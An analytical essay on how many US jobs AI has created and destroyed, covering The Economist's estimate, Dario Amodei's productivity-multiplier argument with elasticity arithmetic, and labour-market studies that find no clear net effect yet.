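The Economist's article does not show the calculation behind its estimate. The simplest way to reach it is to add the magazine's two above-trend figures, 320,000 and 730,000, which gives 1,050,000. Most of the other counts describe the same jobs in a different way.

| Count | Jobs | Whom it covers | What it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, five industries | 320,000 above trend since 2023 | Building trades and equipment makers | Goldman's count and LinkedIn's data-centre count |
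| Lichtenberg, citing Goldman | 212,000 since 2022 | Building trades | The five industries |
| LinkedIn, data centres | Nearly 500,000, 2023 to 2025 | Data-centre staff, probably including some off site | The five industries and the professional occupations |
| The Economist, professional occupations | 730,000 above trend since 2022 | Engineers, developers, mathematicians, data scientists | Both LinkedIn counts and Levanon's |
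| LinkedIn, AI-specific jobs | 640,000, 2023 to 2025 | New AI roles, including annotators | The professional occupations and Levanon's count |
| Levanon | About 700,000 to 1 million | AI companies' professional staff and AI roles elsewhere | The professional occupations and LinkedIn's AI-specific jobs |

Adding up every row would give more than three million jobs but count some people several times. A reasonable sum takes one figure for building and equipment and one for AI occupations. Goldman's 212,000 plus LinkedIn's 640,000 makes about 850,000, and The Economist's 320,000 plus Levanon's higher figure makes about 1.3 million, so a million is well within the range. The agreement between these sums is weaker evidence than it seems, because Levanon's database consists mostly of LinkedIn career histories, and any errors in how people describe their jobs would affect both his figure and LinkedIn's.

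Even simply adding the figures counts some jobs twice. The 320,000 is counted by industry and the 730,000 by occupation, so an electrical engineer at a transformer factory can appear in both. The third group also overlaps with the 730,000, which already includes any developer a software company hires because AI has made programming cheaper.

A bigger difficulty is that The Economist concedes that AI did not create all the jobs in either group, yet the two groups together barely exceed its estimated total. The estimate must therefore either credit AI with nearly all of these jobs or include others, such as AI roles outside the four professions and jobs that come from higher productivity. If AI created only half of the above-trend jobs, the two groups would contribute 525,000, still well above the 200,000 lay-offs. These gains would fall below the lay-offs only if AI's share were less than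 about a fifth.

### Comparing the gains with the losses

The margin is much less certain if gross job losses include people whom companies never hired. The Economist acknowledges that hiring in professional and business services is about 10 per cent below its 2015 to 2019 average. It also reports that since the start of 2023 customer service has lost about a tenth of its jobs, and secretarial and administrative work roughly 15 per cent. Nearly three million Americans work in customer service, so that is close to 300,000 jobs lost in customer service alone, more than all the lay-offs blamed on AI. Secretaries are also a large group, but their numbers were falling long before ChatGPT, and some call-centre work has moved abroad, so only part of these losses can be due to AI.

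Goldman estimated in April that AI had removed a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, after adding 9,000 a month in occupations that it helps. That implies a gross loss of about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 over the year. Losses in 2023 and 2024 were probably smaller, because AI was less capable and fewer companies used it. On these rough assumptions, a million new jobs would exceed the total loss, but half a million might not.

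Goldman also said that its April estimate did not fully capture hiring for data-centre construction or the extra demand that comes from higher productivity and incomes, so the true effect was probably less negative. By the end of May the bank had reduced its estimate to a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month, an improvement that Lichtenberg attributes mainly to construction. The result would be a net gain only if Goldman's method misses many of the new white-collar jobs, which is possible. According to a Brookings review of the research, studies of AI and labour demand look at existing occupations because those are the ones with data, so they can overlook entirely new kinds of work.

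LinkedIn, Kantenga's employer, reports a positive balance partly because it finds very few losses. In January, it said that AI was creating more jobs than it was replacing in the near term, but it did not count the jobs replaced. It blamed slow hiring on high interest rates and economic uncertainty, and found that entry-level jobs had not suffered more than others. A LinkedIn executive writing for the World Economic Forum (2026) acknowledged that AI was affecting jobs "in small pockets". LinkedIn has a commercial interest in the question because its owner, Microsoft, sells AI and builds data centres.

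An earlier count also showed a net gain. ITIF (2025) estimated that AI created about 119,900 American jobs in 2024, while Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked about 12,700 job cuts to it. More than 110,000 of the new jobs were in construction. ITIF calculated that figure by assuming that each large data centre needs about 1,500 workers on site, and did not consider what those workers would have done otherwise. Like The Economist's headline comparison, this one counts new jobs broadly and lost jobs narrowly.

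A Census Bureau survey avoids this mismatch because the same companies answered questions about both. Smith reports that most said AI had not changed their total employment, but more reported an increase than a decrease. Among companies that used AI, 11 per cent said it had introduced a task that nobody there did before, and 10 per cent said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Ramp and Revelio also found that companies tend to hire when they adopt more AI. Smith acknowledges that the Census survey counts companies, not jobs, so one large employer's cuts could outweigh hiring by many small ones.

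The balance has also become less favourable over time. A million jobs between ChatGPT's release and August 2026 is about 22,000 a month. In 2026 employers announced an average of 16,000 AI-related cuts a month, according to The Economist, so lay-offs alone were more than two-thirds of that figure. Job creation has probably sped up too, since Goldman's 9,000 construction jobs a month is well above the average since 2022. But about a third of the 200,000 lay-offs came in the few months before The Economist published its estimate, since Goldman's running total of lay-offs blamed on AI was only 136,000 at the start of June, with data up to April.

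## Amodei's argument that automation multiplies productivity

The Economist's case for job growth among paralegals depends on the old idea that higher productivity can attract enough extra business to keep everyone employed. Dario Amodei's short, much-quoted statement of this idea in May 2026 surprised people who knew him for forecasting mass unemployment. But he had made the same point before, and he kept warning of lasting job losses afterwards. He thinks automation multiplies what each worker can produce until AI can do nearly the whole job, and that the job then disappears.

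### The warnings of May 2025 and January 2026

In May 2025, Amodei forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, along with the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 per cent a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". About seven million Americans were unemployed at the time, out of a labour force of roughly 170 million, so even the low end of his range meant about ten million more people out of work.

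Companies were then using AI mainly to help people do their jobs. Amodei expected them to move towards having AI do the jobs instead, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios describes a sequence in which employers first stop creating positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and then dismiss staff. If that is right, lay-off figures would be among the last to show the change.

Amodei set out his reasoning at length the following January in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", meaning that it can replace human thinking across many occupations at once. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, so a graduate who loses the chance of a job in one field because of software can normally try another. Graduates would not have that option if AI disrupted all three fields together. He also thought AI was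 improving from the bottom of the ability range upwards, and feared that people with less intellectual ability could form an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass", because retraining would not help them much.

In the same essay, Amodei agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, so his forecast is compatible with Altman's claim about jobs so far. Anthropic's own economist, Peter McCrory, had found no significant effect on the American labour market by July 2026, but this conflicts with Amodei's forecast less than Lichtenberg (2026) suggests in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

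### The multiplier and what Amodei said around it

By the autumn of 2025, Amodei was describing automation as a multiplier of productivity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that he said at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code for most teams at Anthropic and that the teams were roughly ten times as productive. Business Insider's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company* quotes him explaining that engineers could edit the code, write the hardest tenth of it, or supervise a group of AI models.

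The January essay applies the same arithmetic to farming, whose automation it describes in three stages. Machines first made farmers better at parts of their work. Then machines took over some tasks completely, and when they did 90 per cent of the job, people could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 per cent. Finally machines did almost everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories. Amodei wrote that AI might follow roughly this course, with workers moving on to other jobs, but that he "would bet pretty strongly against it".

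On 5 May 2026 Amodei repeated the middle stage of his argument at an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York, alongside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this part expands to fill people's time. He was recalling arguments by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, treats the remark as a change of narrative but reports that Amodei qualified it almost immediately. He said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that straining the economy that much could cause "this big disruption".

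Amodei had also described the final stage a few days earlier, in an interview for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit* that a photograph caption dates to 30 April. According to The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, he said people become ten times as productive in the other 10 per cent, then added, "But eventually it gets close to 100%". Bloomberg released the programme, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, on 10 June, five weeks after the May coverage reported the optimistic half of his argument.

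Anthropic published proposals on AI and work the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that the company committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei denies being a "prophet of doom" and says Anthropic tries to help customers do more with the staff they have. But he sees "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, which might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". He adds in a footnote that AI's speed may overwhelm the Jevons paradox, the mechanism he had cited in New York. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also accepts that some displacement may be intrinsic, but does not estimate how much.

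His proposals fit both halves of the argument. Wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job, helps people through a transition and assumes there are other jobs to take. He thought a universal basic income, which doesn't rely on that assumption, might be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. In 2025 he had already suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models, which the government would redistribute.

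Amodei was still giving warnings in late November 2026, when *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) repeated the five-year period. That period ends in May 2030 if counted from the original interview, or eighteen months later if Amodei was now counting from November 2026.

In early December he said that employment risks might limit how fast the United States introduces AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026). He opposed a pause by the American industry alone. 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese news brief, adds that he favoured trying for a verifiable global pause in development, though he thought an agreement extremely unlikely. In June, Anthropic's web page *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already said that governments would need to consider the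 pace of AI's rollout if it became a general substitute for human labour.

### From output per worker to the number of jobs

Suppose a legal case takes a lawyer ten hours, and AI becomes able to do nine of those hours of work at almost no cost. The lawyer now spends one hour on each case and can handle ten cases in the time one used to take. In general, if AI does a share *s* of a job, each unit of output needs only 1 − *s* as much human time, so output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), the productivity multiplier. When *s* is 0.9, the multiplier is 10, as Amodei said.

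The same expression appears in Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science that Amodei also mentioned in New York. When one part of a process becomes much faster, the other parts limit the overall gain. This is a reason to doubt his tenfold figure for programmers, which would require AI to do 90 per cent of the job, not just write 90 per cent of the code. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the writing and nothing else, it saves 36 per cent of the week, and the multiplier is about 1.6. Time spent checking the AI's code would reduce the multiplier further.

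Whether a higher multiplier costs jobs depends on how much more people buy. Suppose that wages are a firm's only cost, that pay stays the same, and that competition passes every saving on to customers. The price then falls to 1 − *s* of its old level. The elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If *e* stays constant all the way down, sales rise by a factor of (1 − *s*)^(−*e*). Dividing the rise in sales by the rise in output per worker gives the change in employment:

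employment afterwards ÷ employment before = (1 − *s*)^(1 − *e*)

Suppose 100 lawyers charge $1,000 a case, then AI takes over 90 per cent of the work and the fee drops to $100. If *e* is 0.5, clients bring about 3.2 times as many cases, but each lawyer can handle ten times as many, so there is work for only 32 lawyers. If *e* is 1, clients bring ten times as many cases and all 100 lawyers stay. If *e* is 1.2, they bring nearly 16 times as many, enough for 158 lawyers.

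| Share of the job that AI does | Output per worker | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1 | Employment if *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.71 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 times | 0.32 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 99% | 100 times | 0.10 | 1 | 2.51 |

Under these assumptions, only the elasticity determines whether the number of jobs grows or shrinks, and more automation makes the gain or loss larger. When Amodei says that "everyone" does the remaining 10 per cent, he is in effect assuming an elasticity of at least 1. Altman's 2025 remark about programmers implies a much higher elasticity, because a hundredfold rise in demand for software after a tenfold fall in its price would be an elasticity of 2. Neither offered a measurement of the elasticity.

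### How the result changes under other assumptions

Wages are rarely a firm's only cost. If they make up half, and the other half (offices, equipment, materials) stays the same, the price falls only from $100 to $55 when AI does 90 per cent of the work. With an elasticity of 1, sales rise by about 82 per cent while each worker produces ten times as much, so employment falls to 18 per cent of its old level. The elasticity would have to be nearly 4 to keep everyone in work. The result is the same if wages are the only cost but the firm passes on just half of the saving. Fees for the AI would also keep the price up.

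The formula also treats workers as interchangeable. A law firm might keep the same number of lawyers but need few new graduates, because AI has taken over the document review they used to start with. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses this problem in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a July 2026 essay on Amodei's remark. He draws on work by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether automation removes the expert or the routine parts of a job. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping is left with unusual cases and client questions. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If AI removes the hardest part instead, more people qualify, and employment may rise while pay falls.

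This makes Amodei's two messages easier to reconcile. The tasks left to people may need experience that beginners don't have, so AI could eliminate many entry-level jobs while multiplying the output of everyone else in the occupation.

Other effects could save more jobs than the formula predicts. Gans and his colleague Avi Goldfarb argue that people do their remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can prepare a better strategy, and a better service may attract more clients at any given price. But with an elasticity of 0.5 and AI doing 90 per cent of the job, better quality would have to more than triple demand to keep all 100 lawyers busy.

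Customers who spend less on lawyers can spend the savings on something else. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, total spending on legal cases falls by 68 per cent, and some of that money will pay for jobs in restaurants or hospitals. Altman's claim is about total employment, which can hold steady even if one occupation loses most of its jobs to AI.

The formula does not include time, which is central to Amodei's objection. People need time to notice that legal advice has become cheap and find new uses for it, so demand usually responds less in the first year than over ten years. If the elasticity is 0.5 at first and 1.2 in the long run, employment in the example falls to 32 per cent of its old level before it rises to 158 per cent. Many of the lawyers could be out of work for years if the technology arrives quickly, even though the occupation ends up larger than before. If it arrives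 slowly, demand would be able to keep up, which might avoid most of the fall.

### The Jevons paradox in banks and on farms

William Stanley Jevons, a British economist, noticed in the nineteenth century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for a given amount of work, but cheaper steam power found so many new uses that total consumption rose. The Jevons paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. For jobs, the resource is human labour, and the paradox requires an elasticity of demand above 1.

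Bank tellers are the usual example of employment growing in this way. Cash machines took over much of their routine work, so banks could run each branch with fewer tellers. According to figures Autor published in 2015, the number of tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, but the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. The United States had about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and 550,000 in 2010.

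It is a modest success. American employment grew by about 40 per cent over those thirty years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce, and banking deregulation accounts for some of the new branches. Teller numbers later fell sharply, which is why Lichtenberg uses them as a warning. Cash machines had left tellers with plenty to do, but customers who bank by phone have little need to visit a branch.

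Farming is the clearest case of declining employment. Amodei writes that about 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that 1 to 2 per cent of the labour force can now do what once needed most of it. He attributes the decline to machines taking over almost all the work. Low elasticity of demand is at least as important, because people do not eat ten times as much bread when it becomes ten times cheaper. Combine harvesters still need operators, and farms would need far more operators if people wanted fifty times as much food. The number of American farm workers kept rising until about 1910, but largely because the population was growing and farming was expanding onto new land.

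The decline of farming didn't leave most Americans without work, because former farm workers and their children found jobs in factories and later in offices. Amodei accepts this and says there is no fixed "lump of labor" for people and machines to share. He worries that AI may be able to do many of the jobs that replace the ones it removes, whereas a tractor could not do the new factory jobs.

### When no human task remains

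Automation multiplies workers' productivity only while people still do part of the job. In the January essay, Amodei imagines a machine that makes widgets but needs someone to load the raw material. If loading takes 1 per cent of the old effort, each worker can make a hundred times as many widgets, and strong demand could keep the whole workforce busy. Once the machine loads itself, the factory needs no workers, however many widgets it sells.

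The formula has a sharp break at the same point. With an elasticity of 1.2, employment rises as AI does more of the job, reaching 2.5 times its old level when AI does 99 per cent, but falls to zero at 100 per cent. Real demand would probably level off well before that, since the elasticity tends to fall once people have most of what they want. Still, job growth in an occupation does not show that its jobs are safe, because their number could rise until shortly before AI learns the last tasks.

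Amodei expects AI to learn the remaining tasks because developers measure where a model is weak, collect examples of the tasks it fails at, and train the next model on them. He mentions that early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, which many people took for a permanent limitation. But a fault in a picture is easy to spot and correct. Some of a lawyer's remaining work is harder to train for, such as persuading a frightened client to settle, and some jobs need a person who can legally take responsibility for a decision.

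He answers four other objections in the essay:

- **Slow adoption.** Some companies will take years to adopt AI. Amodei says he allowed for this when he gave a range of one to five years, and that delay only buys time.
- **Physical work.** People could move into jobs that need hands. He expects AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them.
- **Human contact.** This was Altman's main reason for optimism in May. Amodei is less sure of his answer here, but his sister found that Anthropic's model Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. He doubts that such work could employ nearly everyone.
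- **Comparative advantage.** Even if AI is better at everything, people could specialise in the work where its lead is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with people could outweigh the benefit, and wages could be very low.

The last exchange matters for any count of jobs because economists could record plenty of vacancies at a wage nobody can live on. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping equally well for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay a person more. The outcome would be less severe if computing power stayed scarce, because companies would reserve AI for the most valuable work and leave more of the rest to people.

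Amodei does not claim to have ruled all of this out, and he accepts that the labour market may be resilient enough to adapt. But he ends his list of remedies with the statement "In the end AI will be able to do everything", so he sees the period in which people do the last 10 per cent as temporary. Someone who rejects that statement can accept the whole multiplier argument and remain optimistic about jobs.

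### The choice for companies

He thinks companies have some choice while that period lasts. They can produce the same output with fewer people, which leads to lay-offs, or produce more with the people they have. "But that requires creativity," he said in New York. In January he had called the alternatives "cost savings" and "innovation".

A firm with 100 employees whose productivity has risen tenfold could keep ten of them and sell as much as before. It could also keep all 100, but only if customers will buy ten times as much. If demand for the existing product is too weak for that, the firm has to invent something else to sell, which is presumably why Amodei stressed creativity.

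Competition also limits firms' choice between expanding and cutting staff. One accounting firm can expand by taking clients from its rivals, but not every firm can do this. If one insurer uses AI to process the same claims with a tenth of the staff and cuts its premiums, others may have to follow even if they would rather keep their employees. Amodei wrote in January that the market would "inevitably produce both eventually" and that any competitive AI company would have to serve some customers who wanted to save on labour. Anthropic can encourage its customers to expand instead, but he expected this only to buy time.

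## The case that AI has not yet changed total employment

If many companies were using AI to employ fewer people, workers in the occupations it affects most should be losing work faster than everyone else. Economists who looked for this in American data up to 2026 mostly found no clear sign of it nationally. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), concludes that the effect on overall employment is "likely small". One of its three authors, Erika McEntarfer, ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

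A null result, or a finding of no measurable effect, can mean that there is no effect or that the effect is too small for the method to detect. The difference matters for Altman's claim, which is true if AI has added even slightly more jobs than it has removed.

### The mix of occupations

The Yale Budget Lab's latest analysis, published on 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had changed, but the changes did not clearly follow the arrival of AI at work.

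Martha Gimbel and three colleagues set out the approach in the first edition, in October 2025. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, a shrinking share of people would work in the occupations most at risk. Datamation's *AI Hasn't Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* notes that they measured the change with a dissimilarity index. The standard version of this index takes the change in each occupation's share of all workers, ignores whether it is a rise or a fall, adds the changes up and halves the total:

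index = ½ × the sum of |share now − share at the start|

Suppose office work falls from 50 to 47 per cent of all jobs, while building rises from 30 to 32 per cent and care work from 20 to 21 per cent. The changes add up to 6 points, and the index is half of that, or 3. This means 3 per cent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

The researchers compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of office computers and the internet. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, their own account of the work, reports that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but that this faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The shares of people in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people had not become more likely to come from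 exposed occupations.

The researchers acknowledged that their method would detect a burning house but could miss "a small fire starting on the stove". It could miss losses as small as those Goldman estimates. Even if a full year of those losses, 192,000 jobs, came entirely from highly exposed occupations, the index would move by about a tenth of a point, too little to distinguish from sampling error in a household survey.

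The index also doesn't measure the total number of jobs. If every occupation shrank by 5 per cent, each would keep its share of the workforce and the index would stay at zero. The index is better at putting an upper limit on how much churn AI has caused between occupations. If AI had created three million jobs in some occupations and removed three million from others, total employment would not change, but the index would rise by nearly 2 points.

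In a Substack essay on the first edition, Friedman objected that the available tools cannot detect how AI has changed work. That is partly right, since a programmer who now spends the day checking AI's code is still counted as a programmer. But the objection is about what people do at work, so it has less force against a count of how many people are employed.

### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

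McCrory's essay of July 2026 brings together eighteen months of research at Anthropic. He begins with the American labour market, where unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June, there was roughly one vacancy for every unemployed person, and the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work was close to its highest in decades. 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, adds that new claims for unemployment benefit had been low for four years. AI had spread quickly over the same period, and about a fifth of American companies were using it.

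A strong economy could still hide losses caused by AI, so McCrory relied mainly on a comparison between occupations. He and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had designed it for a study that Anthropic published in March. They gave each occupation a score for "observed exposure" to AI. A task counts towards the score if a language model could in theory make it at least twice as fast and people often use Claude for it at work. It counts in full if Claude does it on its own and half if Claude only helps. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by how much of the working day each takes up.

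Computer programmers had the highest score, with 75 per cent of their work covered. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, scored zero. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment in this group with unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers. Since ChatGPT's release, the exposed group's rate had risen slightly relative to the unexposed group's, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory repeated the analysis with newer data for his July essay and again found no relative rise.

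The researchers roughly estimate that the March study could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among exposed workers. That is enough to detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which they describe as unemployment in the exposed group doubling from 3 to 6 per cent. But the exposed group is a quarter of the American labour force, or about 42 million people, so one point is roughly 420,000 people. Even if every lost job left one more exposed worker unemployed, losses at the rate Goldman estimates could continue for more than two years before reaching that total.

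Many lost jobs would not show up in this way, because the people who held them retire or take other work. The survey also assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never worked. To look for a drop in hiring, Massenkoff and McCrory counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. Entry into exposed occupations was 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. They found no such drop among older workers. The drop fits the decline in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson's team at Stanford had found. McCrory accepted in July that young people were finding it harder to get exposed jobs, but he pointed out that American hiring had slowed more since 2022 than at any other time on record outside a recession, which hurts beginners first.

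Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal found a similar result using a different measure of exposure. They divided workers into fifths by how well AI's abilities match the demands of their occupations. Unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. Their review also cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 5 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on employment, with equal numbers reporting gains and losses. Noah Smith found more gains than losses in the Census figures he used, possibly from a different round of the survey, but the great majority of companies in those figures also reported no effect.

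### Why no occupation has disappeared

McCrory's explanation is that AI cannot yet do anyone's whole job. The Labor Department's O*NET database lists the tasks of several hundred occupations, and he found none in which Claude handles every task. Every job still has parts that require people to coordinate with each other, meet face to face or handle physical objects. These parts limit how much AI can raise productivity and make people who are good at them more valuable. Anthropic also found that Claude tends to do more complex work for users who give it expert instructions, so a company that dismissed its experts would get less out of Claude.

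This explains well why whole occupations survive, but not why the number of people in them has not fallen. AI can remove most of the jobs in an occupation without taking over every task, as in the earlier example of the lawyers. For employment to stay steady, either demand has to grow or AI has to be doing much less of the work than it could.

Anthropic's figures from March support the second possibility. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. The figure for all AI tools must be higher, since Claude is only one of them. If low use is the main reason employment has not fallen, jobs are protected only until companies use AI more. McCrory said only that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

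### Graduates in the summer of 2026

New graduates are a good group to check for early effects, because companies usually stop hiring before they lay people off. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey to follow them up to August 2026. Fairlie and Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought the summer of 2026 might be the first in which enough workplaces used AI for its effect on graduates to be visible.

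Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, because so many people finish university at once. Comparing the summer with the previous spring would show a large rise every year, with or without AI, so they compared the summer of 2026 with the four summers before it.

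They also compared recent graduates with older graduates, who look for similar work but have experience, and with young people without a degree, who are equally new to the labour market but mostly do jobs less exposed to AI. If AI were replacing junior office workers, recent graduates should have fared worse than both groups. But their unemployment rate did not jump in 2026, and it did not rise significantly relative to either group.

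The official unemployment rate leaves out graduates who want a job but have not yet started looking. Fairlie and Wu included these people, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". The resulting rate was nearly two points higher than the official one, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

They could still have missed a moderate effect, because the group is small. If the survey reaches about 1,500 such graduates a month and 7 per cent of them are unemployed, the margin of error for a single month is about 1.3 points. Combining three months reduces the error only somewhat, because the survey interviews the same households several months in a row. A real increase of one point could easily look like chance. Such an increase would be bad for graduates, but if there are about four million of them, it would put only 40,000 more people out of work.

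The choice of earlier summers for comparison also matters. If AI had already made it harder for graduates to find work in 2024 and 2025, the summer of 2026 would not stand out from them. The Stanford review cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that put recent graduates' unemployment at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. Unemployment could rise gradually like that without a sudden jump in 2026. Fairlie and Wu chose several base years because economists disagree about when AI became widespread at work and because the pandemic made earlier years hard to use. They present their results as a description of what happened and do not claim to prove what AI did.

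They did find some evidence of a link with remote work, as graduates' unemployment in 2026 tended to be higher in occupations that people can do from home. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a New York Fed analysis that also found companies less willing to hire recent graduates for remote jobs, and that could not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment by AI. Managers may find it harder to train beginners over video calls than in an office. Jobs that people can do from home are largely done on a computer, so they also tend to be the most exposed to AI. In a study that measured only exposure to AI, an effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

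### Occupations at high risk of substitution

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a June 2026 study by the European Central Bank, found a much clearer difference between occupations but did not conclude that AI had changed total employment. It divided American occupations into three groups by the risk that AI would replace the people in them. Its index starts from exposure to AI and lowers the risk where AI is more likely to support a worker than to replace one. For example, a computer programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed, but the teacher's risk is lower because teaching depends more on a person.

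Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 per cent on average in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and rose by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrical work and high-school teaching. The high-risk group's share of American jobs fell from 35 to 33 per cent, while the low-risk group's rose from 23 to 25 per cent.

Some of this could have come from industries that were shrinking for other reasons. Stock clerks, for example, are at high risk from AI, but they also lose their jobs when a factory moves abroad. Moder and Pommer therefore controlled for industry, comparing occupations within the same part of the economy. High-risk jobs still grew by about 15 percentage points less than low-risk jobs. They concluded that AI had already moved jobs between occupations and that this shift had accelerated since late 2022, but they called its consequences for total employment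 "inconclusive".

They were right to stop there, because the gap fits a net gain as well as a net loss. Suppose employment in the high-risk and low-risk groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, and that AI had no effect on the middle group. The net effect then depends entirely on what that rate would have been:

| Growth from 2019 to 2025 without AI | AI's effect on high-risk jobs | AI's effect on low-risk jobs | Net effect as a share of all 2019 jobs |
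|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | none | +17 points | +3.9% |
| +2.7% | −6.7 points | +10.3 points | about zero |
| +5% | −9 points | +8 points | −1.3% |
| +13% | −17 points | none | −6.0% |

The extreme rows are implausible, but the actual figures of −4 and +13 per cent are the same in every row. Moder and Pommer also left out jobs that come from investment in AI, such as building data centres, and these account for much of the job creation in The Economist's estimate.

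It is also doubtful that AI caused the whole gap. The study starts in the last year before the pandemic, three years before ChatGPT, and does not measure whether companies adopted AI. Moder and Pommer cite research showing that exposure to AI is closely related to working from home, even after controlling for industry. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the deterioration to months before the chatbot's release.

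Much of the difference between the European result and the steady shares in the Yale study comes from method. The Yale study starts in late 2022 and uses a measure of exposure that does not distinguish between AI helping people and replacing them. A shift of two percentage points over six years is also slow enough to look steady over three.

Moder and Pommer found no significant difference in wage growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, got opposite results on both employment and wages. Across 321 occupations, they found no detectable effect on employment, but real wages grew more slowly where people used Claude most, especially among the lowest paid. If they are right, companies may be using AI to hold down pay, and workers could be affected even if employment stays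 steady. The two studies measure AI's influence differently, and neither is conclusive.

### Effects that comparisons cannot detect

All the comparisons between exposed and unexposed workers measure whether one group has done worse than the other. If AI raises or lowers employment equally in both groups, the difference between them does not change, and a larger survey would not solve this problem. Massenkoff and McCrory write in the March study that if unemployment rose for all workers in parallel, they would not attribute it to AI.

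This could happen even if AI replaced only office workers. Suppose AI removes 100,000 office jobs, and half of the people who lose them take shop and restaurant jobs that would have gone to other applicants. There are now 50,000 more unemployed office workers and 50,000 more unemployed shop and restaurant workers. If the two workforces are the same size, their unemployment rates rise by the same amount. The comparison then shows no effect, even though AI has increased unemployment by 100,000 people.

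Job creation can also distort comparisons between occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. When a technology company hires electricians to wire a data centre, the more exposed occupations look worse even though nobody in them has lost a job. AI could also affect every occupation through the wider economy. For example, rising share prices may encourage people to spend more, while heavy borrowing to build data centres may raise interest rates for everyone else.

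The same difficulty appears in the Stanford review's data, where unemployment rose by 0.77 points in one group and 0.85 points in the other. The review reasonably interprets the rise in both groups as a sign that the labour market was weakening in general. But comparing the two groups cannot show how much of the general weakening, if any, came from AI. Economists need a baseline for the whole economy to measure that.

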